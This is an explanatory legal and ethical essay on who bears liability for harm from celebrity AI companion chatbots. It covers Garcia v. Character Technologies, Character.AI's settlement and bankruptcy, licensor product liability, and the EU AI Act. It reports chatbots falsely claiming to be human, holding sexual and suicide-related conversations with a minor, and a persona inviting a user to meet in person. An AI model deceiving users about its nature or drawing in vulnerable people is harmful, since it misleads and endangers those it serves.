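A person harmed by a celebrity companion could blame the licensor who allowed the use of the likeness, the deployer that runs the bot, or the developer that trained the model. A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask what each could have done about the harm and what each gained by taking the risk.

### What each party controls

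| | Licensor | Deployer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Dangers that earlier cases have made public | Dangers to particular users, from what they write | How the model tends to behave, such as agreeing too readily or claiming to be human |
| Prevent | Refuse, or put limits in the licence | Write the instructions, filter replies, check ages, cap spending | Train the model differently, restrict what customers may build |
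| Detect | Very little, unless the licence provides for test results | Any conversation, if the company keeps records | Patterns on its own servers, but nothing from copies that customers run themselves |
| Stop | Withdraw the likeness, though the bot may carry on without it | Change or close the bot at once | Cut off access, though the deployer may find another model |
| Earn | A fee, sometimes a share of revenue | Subscriptions, charges by the minute or advertising | Payment for use of the model |

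A licensor has the most power before signing the contract. Afterwards, she depends largely on what the deployer chooses to tell her. The deployer can change the bot for as long as it runs, and can do so quickly, as Epic did within a morning with its Darth Vader bot in Fortnite. The model developer's control is broad but imprecise, because a change in training affects every company that uses the model, including those whose bots only help with homework.

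The parties with more control over the companion generally earn more from its use. A celebrity who takes a share of per-minute revenue earns more when a lonely fan talks all night, while one on a flat fee does not. A model developer that charges by the amount of text also earns more from long conversations, though its share of what the user pays is probably small.

Character.AI, the defendant in the most important American ruling so far, was both deployer and model developer.

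### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He became withdrawn, quit basketball and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the Daenerys character.

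His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which owns the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She did not sue the makers of *Game of Thrones* or any of its actors, so the case never tested a licensor's responsibility.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. She dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress, and let the rest proceed. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. The order therefore shows which legal theories might work, but not whether Garcia could have proved the allegations.

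Florida's strict liability rules do not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless, but they apply only to products. The company therefore argued that its app was a service. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and one rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son. But Conway followed a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft. In that case, a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because he was complaining about how it worked.

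Conway divided Garcia's complaints the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and treated as design the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design.

The line between content and design would be awkward to draw for a celebrity companion. If a bot claims to be human, the claim is content, but the company's failure to make the bot answer truthfully looks like design. A celebrity's voice is probably design too, since it is present whatever the bot says, though Conway did not have to consider a celebrity's voice.

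The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech and gives users a right to receive them. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she found that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech.

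Conway drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett wrote that someone who writes an algorithm to remove particular views from a website is making an expressive choice, but that this is less clear when the owner leaves the decision to an AI model. Conway was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the app's output was speech at that stage. She left open whether chatbots have any protection.

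### Why Google stayed in the case

Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia had two answers, and Conway allowed both.

The first was that Google had made a component. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway said that Garcia would have no claim if she meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, a Google chatbot model whose methods were public. But Garcia alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and the computing power the app needed to exist.

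Her second answer was that Google had aided the company's wrongdoing. Aiding requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Investors who sued FTX's celebrity promoters failed on the knowledge requirement, but Garcia's allegations were more specific. She alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release the founders' chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Conway also thought Google had tailored its services to Character.AI, which mattered because the Supreme Court had ruled in a case about Twitter and ISIS that ordinary services anyone can use do not count as substantial help.

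Most model developers have a much looser connection to the companions built on their models than Google had. Google had employed both founders before they left to start the company, and it rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers would probably escape the aiding claim. It would be more exposed to the defective-component claim, which does not depend on what the developer knew. A user might argue that a model that readily insists it is human is a defective component of a companion.

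Conway also explained that, under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty of care to take precautions if they are "in a position to control the risk". Under that test, responsibility falls first on the deployer. The test would protect a celebrity who had no say over the bot, but not one who could easily have prevented the harm and did nothing.

### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

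Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle. The filing, quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026), described a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed completion and court approval. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

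Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death or whether Google had supplied a component. The public also does not know how the defendants divided the cost, which would have been the best available evidence of how their own lawyers saw their shares of the risk. No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the order that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. This may be right, but the order only let the claims proceed and did not test whether existing law can decide them. Other suits may take the question further, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Florida has sued OpenAI.

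Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

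The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) said that the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms generally does not take on the seller's old debts, and people with claims have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together, the bids equal about 2% of the Google deal. The court is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December.

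The sale includes users' conversations. The company says that adults' accounts and chat histories will go to the new owner so that the service can continue, but that under-18s' accounts will not. In November, Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported that the sale contract offered to bidders left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. A celebrity who licenses a voice to a start-up should settle in the contract what happens to the voice if the company goes bankrupt, because a new owner may want to use the bot differently.

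The bankruptcy is also a practical reason not to put all the liability on deployers. Many are small companies, and a harmed user may win a claim against one that has no money left. But a rich developer or film star is not responsible merely because they can pay. They must have done something, or failed to do something within their power.

### When a licensor answers for the product

American law has long dealt with people who lend their names to other people's goods. The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which summarises the law for judges but does not bind them. Under section 14, a business that sells or distributes someone else's product as its own, such as a shop that puts its own label on another firm's kettle, has the same liability as the manufacturer.

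Under a comment on that section, the rule does not cover a trademark licensor who merely lets a manufacturer put the trademark on its goods, even if buyers assume the licensor made them, because the licensor is not selling anything. Licensors become liable when they "participate substantially in the design, manufacture, or distribution of the licensee's products".

In 1990, a Connecticut court found that General Motors was not liable for bad transmission fluid that other companies had sold under its Dexron II name, because it had no part in making or selling the fluid. The same year, Arizona's highest court held that Goodyear could be liable for a tyre made by its British affiliate, because Goodyear had a significant role in how the tyres were made and reached customers.

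A celebrity who only licenses her likeness is much more like General Motors than Goodyear. She does not design or sell the bot, and a fan's belief that she did would not change this. Appearing in an advertisement probably does not count as distribution, although endorsement rules may make her separately liable if the bot recommends products. She would come closer to Goodyear if she wrote the persona, approved the replies, sold subscriptions through her own channels and took a share of the revenue.

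A licensor's responsibility is harder to judge when it supplies voice recordings, because they are used to build the product. But the harm in the known cases came from the companion's words or design, and the recordings determine only how the words sound. A licensor whose recordings are not defective should not be responsible for faults in other parts of the product.

The rule could discourage licensors from supervising their chatbots. A careful licensor would want a contract that gives her test results, vetoes and the right to switch the bot off, but a lawyer might use all of these as evidence of participation. The risk is probably modest, because trademark owners already have to check the quality of licensed goods to keep their trademarks, and vetoing sexual role-play is very different from designing a chatbot. Courts could remove the doubt by distinguishing a right to inspect from a right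 to direct.

European law is stricter with licensors. In a 2022 case about a coffee machine that had caused a fire, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Philips counted as a producer because it had allowed its trademark on the machine, even though another company had made it. The judges reasoned that a company that uses its reputation to make a product more attractive can fairly bear liability in return.

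The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, and it treats people as manufacturers if they present themselves as such by putting their name on a product. A singer whose name is on a companion bot may fall outside this definition, because fans might well assume that a software company built it. No court seems to have considered this. However, the argument that people should be liable when they lend their reputation to a product fits a celebrity companion better than an appliance such as a coffee machine.

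### What a model developer can forbid

Model developers control their customers mainly through usage policies, the conditions a company accepts in return for access to a model. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's policies prohibited erotic chat. They also required any product simulating a living person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody".

OpenAI publicly enforced its rules against a political chatbot in January 2024. Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Supporters who had set up an independent fundraising group hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which spoke to voters in an imitation of Phillips's voice. The bot carried a notice that it was an AI tool.

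*The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within days of the launch. OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without consent. After the newspaper asked about those rules, the group had told Delphi to replace OpenAI's model with open-source ones, which anyone can download and run. The bot kept running without OpenAI's model until Delphi took it down in response to the suspension.

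OpenAI acted quickly and did not treat the notice on the bot as an excuse. But the suspension shut the bot down only because Delphi chose to close it. A company whose whole business was one companion could have switched to another model and carried on, as Dean.Bot briefly did.

Enforcement was also uneven. CarynAI ran on an OpenAI model, and the explicit conversations that *Fortune* reported in May 2023 seem to clearly breach OpenAI's ban on erotic chat. OpenAI is not known to have acted against Forever Voices, whose bot stayed online until October. An unenforced policy may even count against the developer, since it shows that the company foresaw the misuse. Courts should be cautious with that argument, because it would encourage developers to write vaguer policies.

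### Providers, deployers and regulators

The EU's AI Act defines some of these terms differently. A "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. The company that runs a companion under its own brand is therefore normally a provider under the Act.

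| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duty relevant to companions |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell companies building on it about its abilities and limits |
| Company that builds and sells the companion | Provider of an AI system | Design it so that users know they are dealing with AI |
| Record label that puts a ready-made companion on its website | Deployer | Disclose that realistic imitations of people are artificial |
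| Celebrity who only licenses a likeness | None | None |

A celebrity who hires programmers to build a companion and sells it under her own name could become a provider herself. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban covers both selling and using such systems, so it can apply to providers and deployers.

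California's SB 243 similarly puts its duties on the company that makes the companion available. US federal regulators have mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companions, approve characters, protect children and make money from engagement. It used its power to study industries without suspecting wrongdoing, and it does not appear to have published findings.

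Mills mentions a 67-page FTC complaint involving companion platforms, but a court or regulator may reject a complaint's accusations. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a newer FTC inquiry into model developers more generally. The FTC issued subpoenas over safety incidents in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither step produced a finding about companions. Italy's privacy regulator has gone further. Mills reports that it fined the deployer of the companion service Replika €5 million, partly over the service's age checks.

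### Whether lending a name creates a duty

The law leaves a celebrity with few duties towards fans, but she may still owe them something morally. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test in 2024 for "digital duplicates", by which they mean partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, divide it into five conditions:

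- The person has given informed consent to the creation and ongoing use of the duplicate.
- The duplicate has at least some minimal positive value.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
- Someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce harm and risk.
- The situation does not require the real person to be present.

Under Danaher and Nyholm's principle, a duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible. One that fails a condition is not necessarily wrong, but it would need some other justification.

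The first condition protects the celebrity, and the third and fourth mainly protect the user, so a signed licence covers only one part of the test. Consent to "ongoing use" also requires more than a signature. Caryn Marjorie's consent to Forever Voices' bot ended when she left, but the bot kept running. Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that minimal value is enough, because AI systems harm the environment and rely on workers in poor conditions. They also discuss a Google advertisement in which a father asked a chatbot to help write his daughter's letter to an athlete she admired. Viewers objected that a fan letter should be personal. A fan who confides suicidal thoughts to a singer's bot needs a real person even more, though not necessarily the singer.

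Danaher and Nyholm's conditions do not specify which party must meet them. The deployer is best placed to meet most of them, but the licensor contributes too. The company pays her because fans trust or love her, and it hopes they will feel some of the same trust or love for its product. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that anyone who leads people to expect something, and can foresee that those people will suffer a loss by relying on it, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A clear warning is sometimes enough.

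In 1969 a California appeals court applied a similar idea to a magazine. It allowed a woman who had slipped in her new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The publisher had encouraged buyers to rely on its judgement and profited from doing so, although it had not made or sold the shoes.

The comparison with a seal of approval helps fans only up to a point. A seal implies that somebody tested the shoes, but a famous face on a chatbot doesn't imply that the bot is safe. Experiments have also found little evidence that a familiar voice makes people trust a bot more. If it doesn't, a celebrity who lends her voice adds little to the danger. Her duty should be stronger when she does more than lend her face or voice, for example by telling fans that the bot is safe or that talking to it is like talking to her. It should also be stronger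 for a girlfriend bot than for one that gives cooking tips, because the user has more to lose.

A reasonable duty for the celebrity would therefore be to find out what the bot will do before she signs, tell fans plainly what she does not control, and use whatever power she still has over the bot if she learns that it is hurting people. She would not have to vouch for every reply.

### The case for each party bearing less

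Defenders of deployers rely mainly on free speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarises Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway's ruling "misses the mark", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". Their point is serious, because millions of people use these services without coming to harm, and a company that faced damages for any sad conversation might stop its bots from discussing sadness at all, which would hurt lonely users most. But free speech is a much better defence of particular sentences than of a missing age check, an unlimited bill or a bot that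 denies being a bot.

A developer can say that it sold a general tool and never saw the companion. Google's spokesman said it "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI's app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google had done to correct problems after 2021. A warning about early research is also weak proof that a company knew a later product was defective. And if developers had to police every companion, they would have to read many intimate conversations. The best reply is that developers can correct some faults in training. In *RealityTest*, models gave honest answers much less often after one added instruction never to admit to being AI, and developers can train their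 models to refuse that instruction.

Heavy liability for licensors would discourage careful licensing, because it would fall on celebrities who agree to a licence and not on those whose likeness a company copies without asking. Minor performers, who need the income most, could least afford the insurance. Licensors may also be victims of the same conduct as users, as the actors were if Meta broke its reported promise to them. These are good reasons not to make licensors guarantee a product, but they don't excuse a celebrity who chose not to ask a few questions before signing.

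### CarynAI, the Cena voice and Big sis Billie

Forever Voices bears most of the responsibility for CarynAI. It chose per-minute charges, set no fixed spending limit and ran the software that encouraged heavy users. Marjorie bears more than an ordinary licensor would, because she promoted the bot as a way to know her and told a reporter that it did not respond to sexual advances, which one test would have disproved. She may also be the closest of these licensors to substantial participation in the product, though public evidence does not show how far she directed its design. In her favour, she publicly described its dangers and closed the later version. OpenAI bears less responsibility because it sold a general service, but after *Fortune*'s report it could have enforced its own rule without reading private chats.

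Responsibility is easier to assign for John Cena's voice in Meta AI, because Meta trained the model, ran the assistant, loosened the limits on romantic role-play and reportedly gave the actors its assurance about sexual content. Cena seems to have had no control over what the assistant said, and nothing in the reports suggests he knew about it before the *Journal* published its tests. Under the *Restatement* he looks like a pure licensor. If he bears any responsibility, it begins with that publication, after which he could have pressed Meta for proof of a fix or asked it to withdraw the voice. He may have done so privately; his representatives did not comment.

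Meta is almost entirely responsible for Big sis Billie's conversation with Thongbue Wongbandue because it supplied the model, wrote the persona and ran the service. The persona no longer used Kendall Jenner's likeness by then, so she had nothing to withdraw. Danaher and Nyholm's test does not cover the later Billie, which was no longer a copy of a real person, but users can need protection even from a companion that raises no question of consent.

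Conway's reasoning would suit a claim over Billie, though a court elsewhere would not have to follow it. The check mark, the place in Wongbandue's inbox and the notice that scrolled away were all design choices. Garcia had also accused Character Technologies of deceptive practices because its characters insisted they were real people, and Conway let that claim proceed. Wongbandue's family would have an unusually clear record of Billie claiming to be real and then inviting him to New York. It would be clear which company to sue, but the family would still have to persuade a court that his fall near a car park was a foreseeable result of the invitation.
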